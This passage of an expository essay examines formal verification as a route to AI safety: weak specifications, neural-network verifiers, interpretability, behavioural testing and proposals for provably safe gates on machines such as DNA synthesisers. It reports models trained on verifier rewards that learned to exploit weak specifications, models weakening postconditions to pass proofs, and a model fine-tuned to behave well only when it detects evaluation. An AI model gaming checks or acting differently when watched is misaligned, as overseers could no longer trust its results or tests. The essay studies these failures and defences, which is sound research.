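A program can pass the tests and still have a weak specification. Vempaty and colleagues ran further checks on 1,316 verified programs that had passed the tests. The checks included whether the postcondition accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and only 40.7 per cent of the programs passed every check.

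Specifications can also omit requirements that everyone takes for granted. Breen and colleagues ran their verified competition programs on the original tests, which limit time and memory. Only 32 of the 75 verified solutions to easy problems passed, and only 6 of the 52 to medium problems. The rest ran too slowly or used too much memory, but none gave a wrong answer. They exceeded the limits partly because they had been converted to Python and partly because the specifications did not limit time or memory, so an AI looking for a program that was easy to verify had no reason to prefer a fast one.

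### When an AI learns to satisfy the verifier

De Moura writes that a proof cannot be gamed, because it covers every input. This is true of whether a program meets its specification, but not of whether the specification is adequate. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded language models whenever Dafny verified their programs, and their success rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. Tan inspected the programs and found that the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and trained a model that could also revise its attempts. Its success rate rose less, from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent, but the gain was a better measure of problems solved.

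Training rewarded these models for passing the check, so it reinforced whatever passed. The models had no plan to deceive anyone. In Yudkowsky's reward-channel example, too, a theorem holds for the formal quantity while what people care about diverges from it.

Developers now build defences into their systems. In *SkillForge*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) instruct the model not to alter the specification while it writes the code, because models commonly weaken a postcondition to make it easier to prove. Breen and colleagues compare the finished file with the original to check that every condition is still there. They also reject commands that tell Dafny to accept a statement without proof, and have another language model look for tricks that the fixed rules miss. These measures protect the specification as written, but they cannot supply a condition that its author forgot.

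### Where a specification can come from

Proofs that take little work to write remove much of one obstacle to proving a program friendly, at least for programs designed with proof in mind. More then depends on the definition of friendliness and the model of the world. Easier proofs help with much ordinary software, because there are practical ways to get a specification without writing it from scratch.

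One way to get a specification is to take it from an existing program. In *lf-lean*, Theorem Labs used AI models to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook on program proofs into Lean from Rocq, an older proof assistant. For each statement, a tool generated a theorem that a correct translation would have to satisfy. The models translated and proved 97 per cent of the statements without help. Six very difficult statements blocked the rest. People spent about 15 hours solving those six, and the models then completed the others. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole translation would have taken people 2.75 person-years. The proofs came to about 215,000 lines, slightly more than seL4's.

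Theorem Labs still had to decide what counts as a correct translation. It required the parts of a statement to match as well as the whole, because the obvious definition was too weak. Mathematicians often treat two objects as equivalent if each can be converted into the other and back without loss. In Lean, any two true statements are equivalent in this sense, so a model could have translated "my C++ compiler is correct" as "true" and proved the translation valid, as long as the compiler really was correct. The stricter definition, once settled, served for all 1,276 statements.

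De Moura suggests a similar approach for new software. A person and an AI write a slow program that is obviously correct, then the AI writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same results. Vempaty and colleagues could detect weak postconditions because their problems came with examples of right and wrong answers. Each method starts from something that already settles what the program should do, such as an older program, a simple version or a set of agreed answers.

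Nobody has an older program that is known to be friendly, so an AI cannot prove that a new one is equivalent to it. People could reject a specification that misclassified examples of good and bad behaviour, but one that classified them all correctly could still be wrong about situations nobody had thought to include. People wanted a proof instead of a test to cover those situations. De Moura himself points out that a specification for a medical device, a voting system or an AI safety monitor contains values as well as logic, and asks who decides what "correct" means. Publishing the specification lets people see what they disagree about, but they still have to agree on it before an AI has anything to prove.

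## What has been proved about trained neural networks

Every program in the record of proved software had an author, human or AI, who wrote its instructions to do a particular job. The most capable AI systems are neural networks, and nobody wrote the part of a network that determines its behaviour. The code fits on a page. It multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answers to the next layer. A programmer can prove useful things about this code, for instance that a network without loops always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations. But the same code can recognise traffic signs or steer an aircraft, depending on the weights, which a training procedure sets by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the network's score on examples.

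The weights of a trained network describe it completely, but the network lacks the structure that proofs about software normally rely on. The developers of the seL4 kernel could find more than 150 invariants because they knew why each piece of the kernel was there. A network's weights have no stated purpose, so a verifier usually has only the arithmetic to work from.

### Bounding a network's output

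Many networks use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two such units,

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 1.5.

The method that takes the least computation is to work out the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct, but they do not prove that y stays below 1.5. For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to exceed x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 1, which is impossible. The method cannot rule this out because it treats the two units as if they had separate inputs.

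Splitting the problem into cases proves that y never exceeds 1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ > x₁, the first unit outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. But each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one.

Sometimes a verifier can avoid splitting by using straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, so

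y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which gives the exact maximum in one step. But the line is only an approximation, and when x₁ = x₂, the true output is 0 while the bound still allows 1. These gaps add up in a network with many layers, so the best current tools calculate such bounds and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

### The aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was the first work to verify networks of a practical size. Earlier tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex handled 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and outputs either a no-conflict advisory or an advisory to turn.

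Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It starts with values that may break some of the network's equations, including the ReLU equations, and fixes these errors one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only when these fixes are not enough, and many units never need splitting. If it proves that no violating input exists, the property holds for every input in the region. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always outputs "no conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

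These are real safety properties, and engineers could state them because each input has a fixed physical meaning. For example, "far enough away" is a distance in feet. The proofs cover only the advice, so they do not establish that the sensors are accurate or that the aircraft will turn in time.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A benchmark by Edoardo Manino shows why it is so hard, by turning logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles are instances of 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

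1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

This is 0 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, which is the only combination that makes the clause false. Otherwise it is 1. A network can evaluate every clause this way and add up the results, using some extra units to reject inputs other than 0 and 1. Its output reaches the number of clauses exactly when the input solves the puzzle. A verifier that quickly settled every question about every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

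Until recently, researchers could prove stronger lower bounds on verification by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Any lower bound that relied on the hypothesis has lost its support. The NP-completeness result still stands because it did not depend on the hypothesis. P versus NP is still open, so a verifier that runs in polynomial time on every network remains possible, though few expect one.

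### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Worst-case theorems are a poor guide to what tools can do with the networks people train. The best evidence comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool settles the task by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

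The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part that year, with 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 24 sets. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks, and its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

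The winner's results on six of the sets show how much depends on the type of network.

| Networks | Weights in each | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
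| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| A large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft tasks use the same networks and properties as the early work, in which runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 tasks within a limit of about two minutes per task. In 47 cases the network lacked the property. The trained networks mostly gave sensible advice, and only a search of the whole input region could show where they did not.

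How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million weights, but it left more than a third of the tasks unsettled for transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply learned quantities by each other, and straight lines approximate these products less well than they approximate ReLUs. The share of tasks settled also depends on how people chose the tasks. The transformer set contains mostly hard cases because its designers removed images that a simpler method could already verify and images for which they found a counterexample.

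A test on 10,000 images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each image, gives a fairer picture of ordinary performance. The researchers had trained these networks to be easier to verify. One network classified 83.5 per cent of the images correctly, and the tool proved for 66.0 per cent that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to two steps on a scale of 255. A similar network, tested for changes of up to eight steps, was less accurate. It classified 57.2 per cent of the images correctly, and the tool proved this stronger guarantee for 35.5 per cent.

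### What the properties leave out

Most of the image properties require only that the label stay the same under slight changes to one particular picture. A person supplies the right label for that picture, and the proof extends it to a very small region around the picture. Like the researchers in the story about tanks, the verifier has no definition of the object to be recognised, since nobody can write a formula for what a cat looks like.

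The sentence classifiers come closest to friendliness. Their designers wanted to guarantee that a chatbot would notice when somebody asks whether it is a robot, or asks a medical question that it could answer harmfully. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. To represent all sentences with the same meaning, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence, converted them to numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them. The property to be verified is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

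α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these tasks and found that the property was false in 61 per cent of them. But a proof covers only the small classifier and leaves out the language model that produced the numbers. Some rewordings may fall outside the box, and a point inside it may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. The verifier did its job completely, and people still do not know whether the chatbot will recognise the question.

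Another set of problems concerns behaviour over time. A network marks some states of a machine as safe, and the verifier must show that every marked state obeys the safety constraint and leads to another marked state. This is the same kind of invariant proof that works for locks. The winner settled all 12 tasks, proving six and refuting six, for machines that can be described by two to six numbers. The verifier needed a mathematical model of how the machine moves as well as the network that controls it.

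The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for the winner and 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for another tool, NeuralSAT. A third tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, far more than any other tool, but it had ten such failures on other sets. The transformer set was unlikely to expose errors because it contained few known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle checks the proof of seL4.

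Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round each result, and two computers may round differently. An input that barely satisfies a property on one machine can therefore violate it on another. The competition's organisers dealt with this by fixing the software that checks each counterexample. This makes the competition fair, but a proved property could still fail on other machines.

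### The distance to language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts something similar to verification on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights; the largest models have trillions. It aims to certify that the model's choice of next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same within a tiny neighbourhood of one input.

The method estimates how far the output could move and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent of inputs for one neighbourhood size, but sampling showed that some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40 per cent, and sampling found no wrong certificates in 150 checks on GPT-2. This is useful evidence but not a proof, because the factor was chosen for passing a test on samples.

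The property is also far from friendliness. The neighbourhood consists only of small changes to the numbers that represent the text, and it might contain no other text. An agent that books a flight or edits a program produces thousands of tokens, each of which depends on the earlier ones and on the outside input it receives. A proof that the agent never does harm would have to cover every such sequence, from any starting text.

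### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

Verifiers that treat the weights as arbitrary numbers have to check a huge number of cases. A proof that uses knowledge of how the network works might need far fewer. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to gain this knowledge by working out what the components of a trained network do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested whether such knowledge makes proofs shorter.

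Researchers trained very small, one-layer transformers to return the largest number in a list. They wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as that the network is right on at least 95 per cent of lists. One way to prove this is to run the network on every list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, about 16.8 million, and each extra number in the list multiplies the total by 64.

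Suppose instead that somebody has worked out that the network does two things. It gives the largest number the most weight (its "attention"), and it outputs whatever number has the most weight. The first claim concerns pairs of numbers and the second concerns single numbers and their effect on each possible answer, so a program can check each with about 64² = 4,096 comparisons. Say it finds that on a certain group of lists

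- the largest number always gets at least 90 per cent of the attention,
- full attention to it would put the right answer at least 10 points ahead of any other, and
- full attention to the other numbers would put the right answer at most 20 points behind.

The right answer then leads by at least 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points on every list in the group, so nobody has to run the network on them. When two numbers are so close that they share the attention, the calculation may not determine the network's answer. The proof counts such undecided lists as errors, which lowers the bound but keeps it true.

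Gross and colleagues found that the more of the network's mechanism they used, the less computation the proof needed. With this method, a wrong explanation produces a weak bound rather than a false theorem, so the bound also measures how good the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this reason and names two later projects that use it, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

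The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call *structureless errors*. A trained network only roughly follows the tidy mechanism that people find in it, and the leftover differences have no pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 such differences, and each could move the result up or down by 0.01. If they are random, they will mostly cancel, giving a total of about 0.3. A short proof cannot cover each one separately, so it has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 10, more than the seven-point lead above. In a deeper network, each layer adds errors to those of the layer before. Gross and colleagues suggest accepting arguments about what typically happens instead of the worst case, but such arguments would not show that something never happens.

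### Could a proof cover a network's aims?

Yudkowsky hoped for a proof about the aims of an AI whose designers had written down its criterion for choosing actions. A language model's code contains no such criterion. A proof about its aims would require finding whatever in the weights serves as that criterion, showing that it meets a definition of friendliness, and showing that nothing else in the network can override it on any input.

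Interpretability researchers have become less hopeful about the complete account this would require. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking their mechanisms into components and describing how these interact. That has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has shifted towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

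The change was partly a response to urgent needs. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their output, and Anthropic has had real incidents of misbehaviour to investigate. The decision therefore does not show that a full account is impossible. But Google DeepMind's team had also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Smith and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*), so two of the leading groups no longer make it their main goal.

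Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes what went wrong with one promising approach. Researchers had found that particular combinations of neurons seemed to stand for particular concepts, and used other AIs to map these combinations. Methods that worked on simple research models failed on real language models, and teams that mapped the same model got different results. A combination labelled "God" also responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection.

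*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It compares this to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A proof of friendly aims that began from such an explanation would need something like the compact-proof method, in which a bad explanation leads to a useless bound.

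Some recent results are more encouraging. The company Goodfire argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than people thought. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a model increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. If a few activations largely determine a model's predictions, people have much less to explain. But that figure is an average over ordinary text. A proof that an AI never acts against people has to cover rare inputs too, and the activations that matter on those inputs may be among the ones that hardly affect the average.

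Even with a complete account of how a network works, someone would still have to define "unfriendly". Gross and colleagues always knew what their network was supposed to do, because "the largest number in a list" has an exact meaning. Developers who cannot prove anything about a network's aims may still be able to put a gate around it that is proved to block certain actions. They would have to define those actions, but not the aims behind them.

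### What tests of behaviour cannot separate

People may be able to infer a model's aims from its behavior even if nobody can read them from its weights. Developers mostly take this approach now, giving a model many test situations and recording how often it acts well. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what such tests can establish if the model can tell that it is being tested.

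In his notation, θ stands for the norms or goals that a model might have. These determine the probability π(a | h, z) that it takes action a, given the conversation so far, h, and any clue z about whether this is a test. Two possibilities θ and θ′ are *behaviourally equivalent* under a set of tests if

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible set of results D

Suppose model A always refuses to help with a crime, and model B refuses only when it detects a test. If B detects every test, the two give identical results. Bayes' rule then makes the tests useless for telling them apart:

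odds of B against A after the tests = odds before × P_B(D)/P_A(D) = odds before × 1

If people thought at the start that B was one ninth as likely as A, they should still think so after a million perfect scores. More tests of the same kind would not change that, whereas in Yudkowsky's example of draws from a barrel, each success made a failure on the next draw less likely.

Santos-Grueiro trained such a model, which shows that one can exist. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when the prompt clearly stated that it was being evaluated, and to behave differently when the prompt only indicated this indirectly. Ordinary training on examples was enough. Because he deliberately trained the model to behave this way, the result isn't evidence of how often training produces such models by accident.

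The argument also depends on B recognising the tests reliably. Suppose B mistakes 1 per cent of tests for real use, independently each time, and misbehaves whenever it makes that mistake. Its chance of getting through 500 tests undetected is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Passing realistic tests can therefore be strong evidence that a model is not like B, provided that the tests are hard to recognise. Santos-Grueiro agrees that tests are valuable for finding particular failures and for measuring behaviour under the conditions tested, but concludes that ruling out every model like B requires information from inside the model.

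A proof could in principle supply this without defining good behaviour at all. If N is the network, the property would be

N(h, z) = N(h, z′) for every h, z and z′

which means that clues about testing make no difference to what it does. The newest format for competition problems can already express properties that compare two runs of the same network. If somebody proved this one, a model that behaved well in a test would behave equally well in real use when faced with the same request. But the aircraft networks have five inputs with known meanings, while a language model gets everything as text. A date, a file name or an unusually tidy set of documents might tell it that it is being tested, and the same details may matter to the task. To state the property, somebody would first have to separate the clues from the request.

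## Proofs of safety relative to a model of the world

A gate can check each action an AI proposes even if nobody understands the network that proposed it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls for such gates on every machine that an AI could use to cause a catastrophe. One example is a DNA-synthesis machine, which builds DNA molecules with a specified sequence. In one of the paper's scenarios, terrorists have an AI design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the plan, the design program, the computer chips, the synthesis machine and the drones would each operate only if given a proof of safety.

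Tegmark and Omohundro use the term *provable contract* for secure hardware that checks an action against a formal rule before the machine can carry it out. This extends proof-carrying code from programs to physical actions. The AI can remain a black box because, however intelligent it is, it cannot make a correct checker accept a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope to replace the neural networks in deployed AI systems with ordinary code that has a proof. Unlike provable contracts, one of their two routes to such code depends on interpretability tools that could extract what a network has learned, and the leading groups have scaled back that research.

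### World-model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the general scheme. Their 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Halpern, who worked on the definition of harm that uses a default utility, and Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three parts:

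- The *world-model* describes mathematically what would happen in the world after each output the AI might produce.
- The *safety specification* states which of those effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* supplies a proof, which others can check, that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world-model.

The world-model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the modellers are unsure, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

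Let M be the set of world-models that experts cannot rule out, a the action the AI proposes, and δ the highest acceptable probability of harm. The gate carries out a only if it has a proof that

P_m(harm | a) ≤ δ for every m in M

If δ is 0, the AI may take only actions that have no chance of causing harm in any of the models. If δ is larger, the requirement is no longer a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because no single run can show that a probability was too high. Dalrymple and colleagues say they use "safety" more broadly.

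### A machine with an approved list

The simplest version of the DNA machine needs hardly any biology. Omohundro later explained that he and Tegmark had assumed a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by something like a biosafety board. If A is that list, the specification is

□(the machine builds x → x ∈ A)

An order would then go through these steps:

1. A customer, or an AI acting for one, submits a sequence x with a digital signature.
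2. A secure chip inside the machine checks that the signature is the board's and that it belongs to exactly this sequence.
3. If the check succeeds, the chip unlocks the synthesiser for this one job. Otherwise the machine builds nothing.
4. If sensors detect somebody tampering with the machine, the chip erases the secret keys it needs to unlock the synthesiser.

Engineers could prove that the control program never unlocks the synthesiser without a successful check. This is an invariant proof like the one for the two locks, and it covers every sequence anybody might submit. It refers only to the machine, so it does not require people to agree on what harm is.

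The proof still assumes that nobody can forge the board's signature, which depends on some mathematical problem being hard. It also assumes that the pumps and valves follow the program's commands, that the board judged every approved sequence correctly, and that the sensors detect every kind of tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro list a formal model of tamper detection among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

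Even if all this holds, the theorem covers only one machine. Omohundro notes that people can buy synthesis machines without such controls for a few thousand dollars. To conclude that nobody will ever make the pathogen, one would also have to show that every machine able to make it has a gate, which depends on law and inspection.

### A machine that accepts new sequences

An approved list is of little use to a researcher who wants to try a molecule that nobody has examined. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious system, in which an AI verifies for any given sequence that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. The world-model now has to relate the structure of molecules to disease, and the specification needs a definition of harm. (Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any such definition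 must be incomplete.)

Suppose the board sets δ at one in a million. The AI submits a new sequence with a proof that, in every model in M, the chance of its producing a working pathogen is at most one in ten million. Nobody knows how likely such a pathogen would be to infect people, so the proof assumes the worst and uses a probability of 1. The bound on harm is therefore

0.0000001 × 1 = one in ten million

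and the machine builds the molecule. For a second sequence, the best bound anybody can prove for the first step is one in a thousand. The machine refuses it, although it may be harmless. As with the Linux verifier, the gate stays sound by rejecting some safe requests.

| | Approved list | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|
| What people must write down | The list, the control program and a model of the machine | The program and the model of the machine, plus a definition of harm, an acceptable risk and models of how sequences cause disease |
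| What a proof can establish | The machine builds only sequences on the list | For every sequence it builds, the probability of harm is below the limit in every model |
| What people must assume | The hardware works, nobody can forge a signature or tamper unnoticed, and the listed sequences are harmless | The hardware works, nobody can bypass the gate, and at least one of the models is right about the risk |

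The bound of one in ten million leaves out the chance that every model in M is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the world-model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million for each order, the formula guarantees a 99 per cent chance that a machine filling 10,000 orders never breaks a flat prohibition. For a thousand such machines, which fill ten million orders between them, the guaranteed chance that none of them breaks it is about 0.005 per cent. The true chance may be far higher, since a mistake in the model need not lead to harm. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence about how often such models fail.

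Much therefore depends on the quality of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of model by how much safety each would provide. A simulator that a machine has learned from data and nobody can read ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they correctly summarise the laws of physics rank higher still. For very complex systems, they expect AI to write much of the model.

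People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check every one. This keeps the proof sound but can make the gate useless. If the model allows a customer to do anything with a molecule, the gate has to refuse every molecule that has any harmful use, including many ordinary medicines and chemicals. To admit them, the modellers must rule out some behaviour, and the guarantee then depends on customers not behaving that way.

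### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) replies to both proposals, and its main example is also the DNA machine. Dickson argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and that no known set of symbols completely describes the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but it did not prove that the rover would land. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

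Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to somebody requires simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would take nearly 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were that simple.

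A simulation also needs data on the body's starting state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people must learn by observation.

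Dickson also complains that engineers' models produce estimates. A structural engineer can estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, but nobody proves that it will stand. Dickson finds an estimate that a DNA machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) also says some papers in the field claim too much, while supporting formal verification as one approach among several.

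Even a perfect proof only covers a design, so a buyer must also know that the actual machine matches it. Dickson points out that the machine might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door, and that checking could require taking it apart. Someone using a chatbot online cannot inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to allow.

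He also doubted that AI would solve these problems in time. He expected it to help find proofs, which it has since done very quickly, but he thought that building the models and gathering the data would remain hard until AI was far better than human experts. The recent successes with Lean and Dafny don't show whether he was right about that, because they start from a specification somebody has already written.

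### What the defenders replied

Omohundro objected that he had never proposed an automatic test of which DNA is safe for humans. He wanted to ensure that no rogue AI could build a sequence missing from the approved list. This is a good answer for a machine that only checks such a list, because it doesn't need to simulate human bodies. But Tegmark and Omohundro had also made the larger claim that Dickson addressed, writing that an AI for biochemical design would not synthesise anything unless it was provably safe for humans. The example from Dalrymple and colleagues likewise requires a judgement about any sequence a customer submits.

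On the difference between estimates and guarantees, Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may itself contain probabilities, so the approach does not require proving that the failure rate is zero. Tegmark and Omohundro had also called for methods of proving that the probabilities of undesirable outcomes are below a stated limit. A proved limit is stronger than an ordinary estimate because the true probability within the model cannot exceed it, but confidence in the limit should be no greater than the evidence for the model justifies.

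Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, gave the fullest reply in early 2025, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof can use it even when the exact temperature is unknown. She calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*, meaning it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot.

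Suppose that a chamber in the DNA machine must stay below 50 degrees. It starts somewhere between 18 and 22 degrees and warms by between 1 and 3 degrees a minute. After t minutes its temperature is at most

22 + 3t

which is 37 degrees after five minutes. The machine is safe for that long, and nobody had to measure the exact starting temperature or simulate a single atom. This answers Dickson's point about initial conditions wherever a range is enough.

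But after ten minutes the bound is 52 degrees, so the proof fails even though the chamber may be at 30. Bounds often widen like this as predictions extend further ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying the system for a limited period, then verifying it again or switching it to a safe mode. For the chamber, the machine could take a new reading every five minutes.

Ammann would also add a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted and hands control to a simpler, more cautious system if they differ. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But the guarantee depends on the model being right, which the proof assumes and the monitor tests. A monitor helps only if there is still time to act. It can turn off a heater before the chamber reaches 50 degrees, but if the model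 is wrong about a pathogen, people may already be infected by the time anybody notices.

The same reader called the idea of finding sound approximations that were also useful "risible". Another reader of the essay asked how one would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The chamber was easy because somebody could measure how fast it warms and be confident that it never warms faster. Nobody knows a comparable limit on what a persuasive message might lead a person to do. The only sound assumption may be that the person could do anything, and a gate that assumed this would block every message.

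Omohundro also argued that people cross millions of bridges every day because engineers have precise rules for building them, and that an AI could prove that a new design follows those rules. A critic answered that the rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still build in a fault. A proof that the design follows the rules would hold for the faulty bridge too. A sound model of the loads and materials would exclude that bridge, but good engineering handbooks are not evidence that anyone has such a model.

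Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reason for optimism. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough. They argue that in such a world, people should be able to build models accurate enough to check the AI's plans. This is plausible, but checking plans is a different task from making them. An attacker needs only one plan that works, and can choose the one whose results are easiest to predict. A verifier has to show that the harm from whatever plan the AI submits stays within a limit, including harm from side effects the AI did not consider. The AI's knowledge may also exist only in its weights, where no verifier can use it.

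Goertzel's objection that physics may change, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats, is easier to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. A DNA machine operates under ordinary conditions, so the uncertainty that matters is about cells and people rather than fundamental physics.

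Ammann's last point is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A written world-model at least lets regulators and the public see those assumptions and object to them. This is an advantage over relying on test results alone, even if the model is incomplete.

### Does every true safety property have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that humanity has no safe option other than provably safe systems. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. In reply to Dickson, Omohundro repeated the claim that whenever a system is safe in some respect, a formal proof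 of this exists.

The claim is correct for a closed machine with finitely many states and exactly specified steps, and it does not rely on Gödel's work. A list of all the machine's reachable states, none of them bad, is a proof of safety, though for most real machines the list would be far too long to write down.

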